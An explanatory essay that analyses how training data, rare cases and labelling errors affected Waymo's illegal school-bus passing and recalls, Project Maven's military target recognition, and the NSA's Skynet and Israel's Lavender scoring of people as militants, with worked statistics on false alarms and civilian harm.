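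By 20 November, Austin ISD had counted 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its school buses. In Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), the district's lawyers described a car that drove past a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road. They demanded that Waymo stop operating while children were travelling to and from school. Waymo refused and maintained that its recent software fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

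On 10 December, Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. It had already updated all of them over the air, so none had to go to a garage. Waymo's explanation, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), involves two parts of the software:

1. The cars already had a feature to stop them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles.
2. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do.
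3. After this change, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes wrongly concluded that it was in the way.
4. The software gave more weight to getting out of the way than to staying still, so the car drove on.

The update reversed that priority. By this account, the cause was a software change and a badly ranked rule, not a lack of school buses in the training data. The data may still have contributed, because companies commonly train prediction models on recorded traffic, but Waymo did not describe in its recall report how it trained this one.

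The explanation also seems incomplete. Waymo said the behaviour appeared only with the August release, which reached most cars in mid-September. Yet Austin's violations began in the first week of classes in August, and Education Week (2026) reports that Atlanta's schools had counted nine violations since May 2025. At least some of those cars probably passed buses for another reason. In the Atlanta case, Waymo said its car could not detect the signals, which is a different fault from misjudging whether it was in the way.

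### Violations after the update

Austin's lawyers complained that five of the 19 violations happened after Waymo wrote, in a letter of 5 November, that updates were in place. These five are weak evidence that the update failed, because Waymo did not finish installing it until 17 November. The last of the 19 violations was on 14 November, so the cars involved may not have had the update yet.

The later violations are harder to explain away because they came after Austin's school district had helped Waymo test its software. In early December, the district gave the company a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers for testing and data collection. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that Waymo brought two cars and the session lasted four hours. The district's transport director, Kris Hafezizadeh, reported another two or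 three violations afterwards. By mid-January 2026, the district had counted 24 in total.

One of these, on 12 January, had a different cause. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a driverless Waymo that was the first vehicle to stop for a bus in Austin. The car then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant, a person in Michigan who advises the cars. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally.

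The assistant's answer was operating data, because the car used it while driving. A better-trained model might not have needed the answer, but a person made the mistake that set the car moving. School Bus Fleet's headline, *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), overstates the NTSB's account, which was preliminary. The agency had not yet determined a probable cause.

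The NTSB later added a 25 March violation to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin*. The NTSB does not yet seem to have published a final report. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety researcher Koopman estimated that the report would take 12 to 24 months from the start of the investigation in January 2026.

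On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had fixed the problem. It found that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, and NHTSA has not reached a conclusion.

That finding is surprising because most of the violations Austin published came before the update. Unless NHTSA counts incidents differently, it must know of many that the school districts have not made public. NHTSA has kept the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post about the filing, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

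Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. There seems to be no public record of a violation in the school year that began in August 2026, which is encouraging. But a car gets a citation only if a camera or police officer catches it, so the lack of citations does not prove that the cars have stopped passing buses.

### Why rare situations are hard to learn

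Even a large fleet can meet some versions of an uncommon situation very rarely. Suppose Waymo's cars meet a stopped school bus once every 10,000 miles. At two million miles a week, they would meet 200 a week. If only one in 1,000 of those buses is at an awkward angle with its lights hidden, the fleet will meet that version about once every five weeks. Such cases contribute almost nothing to the average error that training minimises.

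School buses are also difficult because a small visual detail changes what the car should do. A car may pass a parked bus with its lights off but has to wait if they are flashing. A single camera frame may catch the lights between flashes, so the software has to combine several frames.

Some driving models learn by imitating recordings of human drivers, so any illegal passes in the recordings act as wrong labels. Austin's school buses record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, nearly all by human drivers. There is no evidence that Waymo's cars learned to pass buses this way, but if they did, collecting more recordings of ordinary traffic would not correct the error.

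Car makers have three main ways to get more examples of rare situations. The cheapest is to search the logs of their own fleet. The cars record far more than people can label, so engineers look for moments when a car braked hard, requested remote help or had conflicting sensor readings, then label those and add them to the training data. Waymo's engineers found the school bus problem through similar monitoring in October 2025, while investigating a rise in the number of cars passing extended stop arms.

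Log mining can miss errors that the software made with high confidence. If a car classifies a school bus loading children as parked and drives past smoothly, its logs may show no hard braking or request for help. Outside records, such as the footage from Austin's buses, can reveal such errors.

Engineers can also simulate rare situations. They rebuild a recorded scene in software, reposition the bus or add a child stepping into the road, and run the driving software through thousands of versions. Simulation works well for testing decisions, such as whether a waiting car should move off, but is less reliable for testing detection, because artificial images of flashing lights may differ from what a real camera records at dawn or in rain.

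The third method is to stage the situation with real vehicles, as Waymo did in December. This produces realistic examples of exactly what is missing, but usually not many. It is also a poor way to show that a rare failure has gone. If a car makes n independent approaches without an error, the 95% upper limit on its true failure rate is approximately

3 / n

Even if the two cars made 200 approaches in those four hours and stopped correctly every time, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1.5%. At the 200 encounters a week assumed above, that would mean three violations a week. A parking lot also lacks the traffic, side streets and parked cars that make real encounters difficult.

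Waymo has had trouble with other uncommon situations too. In May 2026, it filed a recall because its cars might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane on a fast road, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). More pictures of floods would not fix that, since the cars had already detected the water. A second recall in June concerned cars that drove at speed into freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) says the cars may have failed to recognise the zone or given priority to avoiding some other hazard. More examples of construction zones are likely to help only with the first problem.

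In November, Waymo suspended driverless freeway rides in all its markets after two traffic incidents led California regulators to intervene (Weaver, 2026, *Waymo temporarily suspends driverless freeway rides in all markets*).

### Waymo's overall safety record

Despite these failures, Waymo's cars have far fewer serious crashes per mile than human drivers. By the end of June 2026, they had driven about 271 million miles without anyone at the wheel. Waymo calculates that they had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities, and 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag inflated. Both figures include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

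The comparison uses crashes per mile:

reduction = 1 − (Waymo's crash rate / human crash rate)

An earlier study using the same method, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covered 56.7 million miles. It took Waymo's crashes from the reports that companies must file with NHTSA. For human drivers, it combined police crash records with state estimates of miles driven, and matched vehicle types, road types and locations. Matching matters because a mile on a city street carries different risks from a mile on a rural highway.

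Waymo's 95% reduction in serious crashes corresponds to 55 fewer crashes, which implies that its cars had about three where human drivers would have had 58. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from roughly 85% to 99%, allowing for chance alone. Hawkins (2026) reports that some safety advocates consider the data incomplete, and Waymo does the calculations itself. But these problems would have to be very large to account for the whole difference.

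The school-bus violations do not appear in these figures at all, because none of them caused a collision. Even if they had made the cars much more dangerous near buses, the average would hardly have changed. Suppose 0.1% of driving takes place near stopped school buses, and Waymo's cars have ten times the human crash rate there but only 5% of it everywhere else. Their overall rate compared with human drivers would be

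(0.999 × 0.05) + (0.001 × 10) = 0.06

The reduction would still be 94%, so the average would hide the problem, as it did with the missed enlarged hearts.

Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, was confident that its cars are also safer than human drivers around school buses, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). That may be true, since human drivers in Austin illegally pass stopped school buses thousands of times a year, but they also drive many more miles than Waymo's cars. To settle the question, Waymo would have to publish how many stopped buses its cars encounter and how many they pass illegally, and someone would have to measure the same rate for human drivers.

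A Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026. The child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV and had minor injuries, according to NHTSA (2026), which opened a separate investigation. Research detectors miss children more often than they miss adults, but no public evidence shows that this car failed to detect the child or that its training data contributed to the collision.

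## Project Maven: target recognition trained on desert footage

Project Maven is a US military programme that uses machine learning to pick out people, vehicles and buildings in drone and satellite images. Much of its early training footage showed deserts, and its models did badly over jungle and snow, a clear case of distribution shift in a deployed system. The military has used Maven in strikes that killed civilians, but nobody has traced a death to its training data.

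The Pentagon publishes very little about Maven's accuracy. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reports that the programme has a classified budget and has been exempt from public-records requests for years. Most of the public evidence comes from one reporter, Katrina Manson of Bloomberg, who conducted hundreds of interviews for her book *Project Maven* (2026). Outsiders have no published test reports to check the book's figures against.

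### What the software does

By 2017, American drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Manson describes five people who stared at one screen all day and still missed a lot (Bateman and Manson, 2026, *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*). Robert Work, the deputy defence secretary, approved Maven that April, and a Marine colonel, Drew Cukor, ran it until late 2021. Officials presented it as a way to sort footage, but Manson says in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare* that Cukor and his backers intended from the start to use it for targeting.

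Like the pedestrian detectors, Maven's early models examined each video frame separately. A model might detect a truck in one frame and miss it in the next, so the markings on the screen flickered and distracted the analysts, as Manson explains in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, an interview with Hendrix (2026).

The detections now appear in Maven Smart System, a program made by the software company Palantir. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes how it works. A yellow box marks a possible target on the screen. The user can select it, compare the aircraft or weapons that could hit it, and order the strike without leaving the program. In 2024, the version used by Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. The error behind a wrong strike could therefore come from a recognition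 model, another data source, or the person who approves the strike.

### Where the footage and labels came from

The first models had learned from ordinary photographs. In Texas Public Radio's *The secret campaign within the Pentagon to bring AI into combat* (2026), Manson says they could recognise the tiers of a wedding cake, a bridal veil and a groom's suit. But wedding photographs show almost nothing about how a truck looks from high above, so the models had to learn that from drone footage.

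The Maven team could not use the several years of video that the military had stored. The recordings were in cupboards and did not work with current systems, Manson told The Wire China. The team had to persuade different units to let it collect new footage, most of which came from places where American drones were already flying, such as Somalia, Iraq and Afghanistan. The earliest models were trained on thousands of hours of video from Somalia, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026). The footage was skewed towards dry landscapes because the team used what it could get, much as developers of medical systems used data from the hospitals that had records to share.

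According to a review of Manson's book, *Point, click, destroy* (2026), when the team tried to build a model to find submarines, it learned that the navy's submarine-hunting planes wiped their hard drives after every mission, so some useful data was lost before anyone could label it. The review adds that a single model might need 10,000 accurately labelled images.

Accurate labels were hard to get. The first labellers were volunteers from the armed services, and their work was inconsistent. Some got so fed up that they scrawled swear words on the images. The team then tried several companies, with mixed results. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over much of Maven's image work, has a $700 million contract for labelling alone. Manson told The Wire China that problems remain.

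How much the bad labels mattered depends on whether the mistakes were random or followed a pattern, such as volunteers regularly skipping trucks half hidden under trees. There seems to be no public record of which mistakes were common.

### Failures outside the desert

| Place | Conditions | Reported performance |
|---|---|---|
| Somalia, from December 2017 | First use in the field | More than half of detections wrong |
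| Afghanistan, from 2018 | Dry, dusty ground | Trees labelled as people at first, later about 70% success |
| Philippines | Green jungle, different objects | 30% or lower |
| Ukraine, 2022 | Snow, Russian tanks, wrecked tanks | 10% to 30%, then higher after retraining |

In Somalia, the software labelled clouds as school buses, and the special forces who were supposed to use it soon disconnected it. They later found it helpful at times. During one live raid, it detected a person hiding in bushes whom no analyst had seen. But Kraus reports that more than half of its detections were wrong.

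Poor labels and immature technology are more likely causes of the Somalia errors than desert-heavy training data, because the models had trained on video from Somalia.

The Philippines is a much better example of skew. Manson told The Wire China that models that had become reasonably good in the desert "couldn't recognize anything" there. Both the background and the objects were different, and nobody has published a test that separates their effects. Jungle pictures of almost any vehicle would have helped if the green background was the problem, but if it was the objects, the team needed pictures of those particular objects.

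In Ukraine, the models failed to recognise tanks and struggled to find anything in snow. They also could not distinguish an intact tank from one whose turret had been blown off, which an army needs to do when deciding whether to fire again. More pictures of intact tanks would not have taught the models the difference.

The Americans collected new satellite images, including some of the long column of Russian tanks on the road to Kyiv, and asked Microsoft, Amazon and other suppliers to retrain their models overnight. The scores began to recover, although Manson gives no final figure. By May 2022, US soldiers were often passing the locations of possible targets to Ukraine. According to Kraus, they sent 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest.

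The recovery is fairly good evidence that the models had lacked suitable training data, but retraining was not the only change. The military had reduced more than 1,500 models to about two dozen for use in Ukraine, presumably keeping the better ones. The snow had also melted by May, which would have raised the scores even without retraining.

False alarms remained common. Long after its arrival in Ukraine, Maven was still producing ten incorrect detections for every square kilometre it assessed, according to *Point, click, destroy*. Suppose it searched 100 square kilometres that contained 50 military vehicles and found every one. The share of its detections that were real would be

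50 / (50 + 1,000) = 4.8%

An analyst would have to reject 20 false detections for each real vehicle. The vehicle count is invented, but most of any landscape contains no targets, so even a model that rarely makes a mistake about a given patch of ground can produce more false detections than correct ones.

### Accuracy without a human baseline

Public accounts of Maven rarely define "accuracy". A score of 30% could mean that the software found 30% of the vehicles, or that 30% of its detections were correct. The Somalia figure is the share of detections that were wrong, so it is not directly comparable with the Ukrainian scores.

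The Maven team also did not know how accurate its human analysts were, so it was hard to tell whether the software was better or worse. Some of the team thought the comparison was unfair anyway, because software could search areas too vast for any human and leave people to check what it found. That is a good reason to use the software, but it does not show that the detections are right. West Point's Modern War Institute (2026) similarly notes that algorithms can exceed people at identifying objects at scale, but not necessarily in accuracy.

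By 2024, tests had shown Maven identifying objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for analysts working with the army's 18th Airborne Corps, according to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, which summarises a Bloomberg report. Maven's success rate was lower outside deserts.

If those percentages are the shares of objects found, Maven missed 40 in 100 and the analysts missed 16. What this means in practice depends on how they work together. Analysts who look only at Maven's detections can reject false alarms but will never see the 40 objects it missed. If they also search the images themselves, and their misses are unrelated to Maven's, the two together would miss

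0.40 × 0.16 = 6.4%

The real figure would be higher, because a camouflaged truck is hard for both to see. When nobody has time to watch the footage, finding 60% of the objects is better than finding none.

The 2024 figures are dated. Image recognition has improved a great deal since then, and Maven's models probably have too, but there does not seem to be a newer public score. CSIS reports dramatic improvement since a series of exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which about 20 people using Maven Smart System matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting team of more than 2,000. That comparison measures how much work a small team can do and does not show how often its targets are correct.

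### A correct detection in Barisha

In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, two friends were driving a man named Barakat home from work at an olive press. Most American surveillance was focused on the compound. Maven detected the men's vehicle, which human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. According to *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), Barakat lost his right arm, and his friends Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo died.

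The software had found a real vehicle. If the three men were farm workers on their way home, as Barakat says, people wrongly judged them to be a threat. More varied training data would not have prevented that mistake. A worse detector might have saved the men by missing their vehicle, although the soldiers could still have noticed it themselves.

The US military rejected Barakat's claim. The Pentagon opened a second review after an investigation by the broadcaster NPR, but never released the results.

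After American strikes in Iraq and Syria in February 2024, Central Command's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, said that Maven had helped identify the targets. The Pentagon later admitted that there had been one civilian casualty. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, identified him as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. There is no public account of what the software detected where he was hit, so the error could have been in the recognition, the choice of target or the weapon's effects.

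### More strikes and more deaths in Somalia

Airwars has also counted alleged US strikes in Somalia, which makes it possible to compare the two years before Maven arrived in December 2017 with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) relays these figures from Shabibi's article:

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
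| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes reported to have killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. Minimum deaths per strike rose from 0.39 to 0.52. The total rise can be split into two factors:

79 / 25 ≈ 2.4 (more strikes) × 1.3 (more deaths per strike)

At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths correspond to the larger number of strikes and 19 to the higher death rate.

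Even the change from one strike in seven (roughly nine harmful strikes out of 64) to one in five (31 out of 153) is uncertain. If the underlying risk had stayed the same, chance would produce a difference at least that large about a quarter of the time.

The rules for strikes also changed. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened the requirement that US forces there have near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Either change could have led to more strikes and more civilian deaths without any new software.

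The special forces disconnected Maven early on and so could not have chosen many targets with it, which makes it less likely that the software caused much of the rise, at least at first. But Maven was meant to find more targets faster, so strikes would be expected to increase if it worked. In that case, it could have contributed to civilian deaths even when it worked as intended, as well as when it made mistakes.

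Shabibi rightly argues that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm. But the Somalia figures cannot show that it increased harm either, and Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed. Investigations of individual strikes would be more informative than totals. In one inquiry, described by the Pulitzer Center (2023), the Pentagon acknowledged that an American attack in Somalia in 2018 killed a woman and a child. Researchers would need to know what Maven detected before each strike to test whether it played a part in such deaths, but the Pentagon rarely discloses even whether a strike used AI.

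### The school in Minab

On the first day of the US war with Iran in 2026, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. At least 168 people died, more than 100 of them children under 12, according to UN and Iranian officials cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). The school was less than 100 yards from an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base. It had once been inside the base's perimeter, but satellite images show that a wall separated the two by 2016.

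The public findings on the strike are still preliminary. Central Command's first assessment was that American intelligence maps did not show that the building had been converted to civilian use. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* says the school was on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision, but cites officials who told the *New York Times* that new technology was unlikely to be responsible and blamed "human error in wartime". When Manson discussed the strike on the radio programme Fresh Air, the Pentagon was still investigating whether Maven had played any part.

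Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), so it may well have handled the Minab target at some stage. Even with evidence that Maven "supported" the strike, investigators would still have to establish whether it recommended the school, displayed an entry that a person had made years earlier, or only helped to assign the missile.

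If the maps were the cause, the fault was in the operating data, and retraining the recognition models would not have fixed it. Maven's display can outline schools and hospitals in blue as places not to strike, but only if its records identify them correctly.

Recognition software could still have helped by comparing recent satellite images with old target records. The wall had been visible in satellite images for about a decade, so the software might have flagged the change, and an analyst could then have checked what the building had become. Someone would have had to set the software to look for reasons not to strike as well as for targets.

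The pace of the war left less time for such checks. US forces hit about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 by 9 April, according to Vision of Humanity. Commanders make the final decision, but Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that the process behind it now moves so fast that the ability to cross-check is eroding. She had earlier reported that Maven Smart System's developers counted six points in the targeting process that involved a person, and that software was replacing people at three of them. One officer described approving the software's conclusions with "Accept. Accept. Accept.", which is at least a warning sign of automation bias.

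### Whether better recognition saves civilians

Many people who worked on Maven believed, with some grounds, that it would save lives. In one case, American forces were about to launch a drone strike when an analyst noticed a shepherd walking into view. The analyst had taken 40 seconds to see him, and a delay that long can easily get a bystander killed. When the team ran Maven on the same video, it detected him in less than a second.

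That test used recorded video, and the analyst had already noticed the shepherd in time, so the software did not save a life, but the test shows a possible benefit. It is also only one favourable example. Maven might have missed other people, or marked so many rocks and trees as people that the operators would have ignored a correct warning.

The best-known argument concerns a US drone strike in Kabul in August 2021 that killed ten civilians. Airwars notes that the US had wrongly identified an aid worker, Zemari Ahmadi, as an Islamic State militant. The military had not used Maven for the strike. Google had withdrawn from the project in 2018 after protests by its employees. A member of the Maven team later claimed that this withdrawal delayed AI for drone cameras, and that the ten would have lived without the delay.

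This claim is overstated. The main mistake was misjudging who Ahmadi was and what he was doing, and a model that labels objects "person" or "vehicle" cannot correct that. Maven could have helped if it had detected bystanders whom the operators had overlooked. But a perfect detector would also have found Ahmadi and his car, which might have made the operators more confident in the wrong target. Judging who is a militant is a separate task, which other software attempts by rating individuals.

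Another Maven team member, who had witnessed an American friendly-fire attack in 2011, told Manson that an algorithm would never have taken the shot and that "the machine can't be worse than a human". But in the 2024 test, the analysts did much better than the software. Software may still be better at particular jobs, such as tracking friendly soldiers in a confused fight. Manson reports that Maven sometimes located Marines quickly enough for commanders to account for them before calling in a missile.

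Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* that AI could help militaries improve their record on civilian casualties, provided that humans remain accountable.

A Google engineer who had opposed the project complained that people always say AI will save lives but "don't really specify how". Kraus replies that the mechanism is easy to specify, because software can spot civilians whom people miss, but accepts that the overall effect is unclear. The disagreement is largely about two quantities:

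civilians harmed = number of strikes × civilians harmed per strike

Maven's supporters usually talk about reducing harm per strike, while many critics worry about the number of strikes. An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told Manson that computer vision had raised the number of targets the US could hit in a day from under 100 to 1,000, and that language models had raised it to 5,000. If a military made ten times as many strikes, it would have to cut the harm per strike by 90% to keep the total the same. But a military that can hit more targets won't necessarily do so, and it could use better recognition to make the same number of strikes more carefully.

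Recent staff cuts suggest that the Pentagon has other priorities. Air Force Times cites a Politico report that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of the military's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence by about 90%, and Central Command's civilian casualty assessment team from ten people to one. With so few people to investigate mistakes, the military will also have less information to correct its models.

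The military could test the claim about saving lives much more directly. It has video of past strikes, including some that killed civilians. Researchers could run current models on a large sample of that video, without telling the operators the outcome, and count how often the software detected a civilian soon enough to stop the strike. They would also need to count false warnings. If such a study exists, the Pentagon does not seem to have published it.

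### Recognition aboard drones

When Maven runs on a server, a person can reject a false detection before anyone fires, but a drone that selects its own target lacks this check. The case for building such drones is that an enemy can jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot. In Ukraine, many pilots avoid jamming by controlling the drone through a fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind it, so a person can still choose the target. A cable would be impractical over the long distances in a war around Taiwan, which is one reason the US wants drones that recognise targets by themselves.

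Manson estimates that Ukraine and Russia may each produce about four million drones this year, but there is very little public evidence on how accurately any of them recognise targets. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian weapon maker, said autonomous targeting works for "massive offensive operations, where targets are not camouflaged", according to Air Force Times. This is one manufacturer's opinion rather than a test result, but it is plausible because a row of vehicles in the open is much easier to recognise than a single one under netting, and probably looks more like the training images.

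In March 2026, Manson said that automatic target recognition "has not been successful" on US drones. Starting in 2023, the military collected a huge number of images of Chinese ships and trained Maven models on them. The models could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer, and officials showed a video of this to General Dan Caine, the most senior US military officer. But on a drone boat with only one camera, a little sea spray on the lens could make the software lose track of a ship.

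Maven had other problems besides skewed data. Suppliers delivered models late, and the software was difficult to install on many different drones. Some manufacturers also preferred their own recognition models, although Manson understands that these had been trained on far less data than Maven's.

US officials have told Manson that they would accept more errors at sea than in a city, because a weapon that misses a ship usually hits water. That assumes civilian vessels have left the area. A model that cannot distinguish between types of ship could not be used to check this, and it would classify a fishing boat whose crew had not heard the warning as another target.

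The US has already tried early versions of such weapons around Ukraine. The CIA smuggled in explosive jet skis designed to navigate and attack on their own, and one later washed up in Turkey. There seem to be no published figures on how often these weapons, or Ukraine's own autonomous drones, miss a real target or choose a wrong one.

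## Skynet and Lavender: software that labels people as militants

Project Maven's models detect objects visible in an image, such as a truck. An image usually doesn't show whether the driver is a militant, so intelligence agencies have built software that estimates this from phone and movement records. The best-known examples are Skynet, which the US National Security Agency (NSA) tried on phone records from Pakistan, and Lavender, which Israel has used in Gaza. Outsiders know about Skynet from leaked slides. They know about Lavender mostly from Israeli intelligence officers who spoke to journalists anonymously, and Israel's military disputes the officers' account.

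### Scoring people from phone records

A mobile network records which phones call each other, when, and through which masts. An agency with these records can calculate features for each phone, such as how many places it visits in a month. *The NSA’s SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people* (2016) reports that Skynet used more than 80 features and worked out who travels together, shares contacts and stays overnight with friends. A model trained on such features gives high scores to people whose records resemble those of known militants.

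The main weakness of this software is its training labels. Militants hide their membership, so an agency can often confirm it only after capturing someone, killing them or watching them for a long time. Confirmed examples are therefore few, and their records may be years old. The examples also include only people the agency chose to investigate. Everyone else has no label, and developers often treat these people as innocent when training the software.

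Learning from a few confirmed cases and a mass of unknown ones is called positive-unlabelled learning. If x stands for a person's features, then

P(on the agency's list | x) = P(militant | x) × P(identified | militant, x)

Suppose 2% of people in each of two districts are militants, and the agency has identified half of them in the first district but only a tenth in the second. Multiplying these rates, as in the correction for untested hospital patients, gives a list containing 1% of people in the first district and 0.2% in the second. A model trained on this list that can tell the districts apart will score people in the first five times as high, though the true risk is the same. The agency may take the higher scores as evidence that it was right to watch the first district.

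### Seven known couriers

The NSA wanted to find people who carried messages for al-Qaeda's leaders. According to the June 2012 slides that The Intercept published as *SKYNET* (2015), the agency had seven pairs of phone and SIM numbers from known couriers. It planned to search about 55 million phones that had been seen in Pakistan and had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan.

The analysts' first method averaged the couriers' features and looked for phones close to that average. The second was a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees. The analysts trained it on six of the seven pairs, plus 100,000 randomly chosen phones that they assumed belonged to innocent people, and checked whether it could find the seventh. They repeated this with each pair left out in turn. The table gives the false-alarm rate when the threshold was set to miss half of the couriers, and the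 number of false alarms that rate would produce across 55 million phones.

| Method | False-alarm rate | False alarms among 55 million phones |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 27.5 million |
| Closeness to the average courier | 20% | 11 million |
| Random forest | 0.18% | 99,000 |
| Random forest with extra labels | 0.008% | 4,400 |

For the extra labels, the analysts searched the NSA's own reports for the word "courier" and kept mobile numbers with "interesting" travel patterns. This was partly circular, because the model also used travel to recognise couriers. The benefit of the extra labels is also less clear than the last row suggests. The slides give a second measure, mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of 1 divided by each held-out courier's place in the ranking. It worsened slightly with the extra labels, from about 1/10 to 1/14.

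Seven examples are far too few to measure a miss rate. If the random forest found three or four of them, its true miss rate could be from roughly 15% to 85%.

The statistician Patrick Ball made a different criticism. According to ZME Science, he said the NSA's assessment was "ridiculously optimistic" if it had tested the model on the same records it used for training. Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people* presents this flaw as established, but the analysts did leave each courier out of the training data when testing the model on that courier. The slides do not make clear, however, whether the analysts counted false alarms on the same random phones, from a set of 100,000, that they had used for training. If they did, the rate for new phones could be much higher than 0.18%, because a random forest can come close to memorising its training examples.

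The NSA also ran the forest on all 55 million phones. It was already monitoring 21 of the 500 highest-ranked phones, which the analysts took as a sign that they were "on the right track". A random 500 would have included 0.64 monitored phones on average. But that average implies that the NSA was monitoring some 70,000 phones in Pakistan, and most of their users were surely not couriers. So the result shows that the model's rankings matched the agency's existing suspicions, which the model had partly learned from the agency's reports. Some of the 21 may also have been training examples, since it is unclear whether the analysts removed those before making the ranking.

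Among phones that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore, the one with the highest score probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, a journalist for Al Jazeera. The slide lists him as a member of a terrorist group and gives his number in TIDE, the US government's database of suspected terrorists. Officials had apparently already put him on a list, and the score seemed to confirm their suspicion. But a reporter who covers militants has to travel to where they are and talk to people who know them, and in phone records that can look very much like a courier's work.

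### A small percentage of 55 million

A false-alarm rate of 0.18% sounds low, and in a test on 100,000 phones it amounts to 180 mistakes. Over the whole population it is

0.0018 × 55,000,000 = 99,000

If each phone belongs to one person, that is 99,000 innocent people. Suppose there were also 1,000 real couriers in Pakistan, of whom the forest would find half. A flagged person would then have the following chance of being a courier:

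500 / (500 + 99,000) = 0.5%

With the extra labels, the chance would be about 10%. The number of couriers is invented, but the first result would be poor with any plausible number. For half of the flagged people to be couriers, Pakistan would need about 198,000 of them.

The NSA could work down from the top of the ranking instead of treating everyone above that threshold as a suspect. Stopping at 500 people would limit the number of false alarms, but nearly all 500 might still be wrongly flagged.

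There is no public evidence that the United States has ever based a strike on a Skynet score. The slides describe preliminary results from an experiment. An agency looking for al-Qaeda's leaders may also prefer following a courier to killing him. The headlines about thousands of innocent deaths therefore go well beyond what the documents support.

### Lavender's labels and threshold

On 7 October 2023, militants led by Hamas, the group that governed Gaza, killed about 1,200 people in Israel and abducted 240. In the war that followed, the Israeli army decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target, whatever their rank, according to *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation by +972 Magazine and the Hebrew news site Local Call that relied on six Israeli intelligence officers. In earlier wars, the army had a few dozen such targets, all senior, and officers checked the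 evidence against each one, which they could not do for tens of thousands of people.

The officers said Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. At its peak, it marked 37,000 people as suspected militants. *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (Woodcock and Rehak, 2026) describes this as positive-unlabelled learning, in which the software scores everyone else by how closely they resemble a few confirmed militants.

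A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers, who carry out rescues and fight fires, in the training data. He expected the software to mark more civilians as a result, because it would learn to treat these workers' patterns of communication as suspicious. This is a labelling fault, like the hospital risk score's use of cost as a measure of illness.

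Even where their labels were right, the known militants were probably not representative of the people the army was looking for. A senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., said that Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war. If so, most of the confirmed examples would have been more senior men, who may use their phones quite differently.

War also makes some behavior associated with militants more common among civilians. A book that Abraham attributes to the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's electronic intelligence unit, gives changing phones every few months and changing address often as examples of features that could raise a person's score. The book does not name Lavender, but if Lavender used features like these, it would have been more likely to mark civilians as militants once the bombing started, because many had to leave home and share phones.

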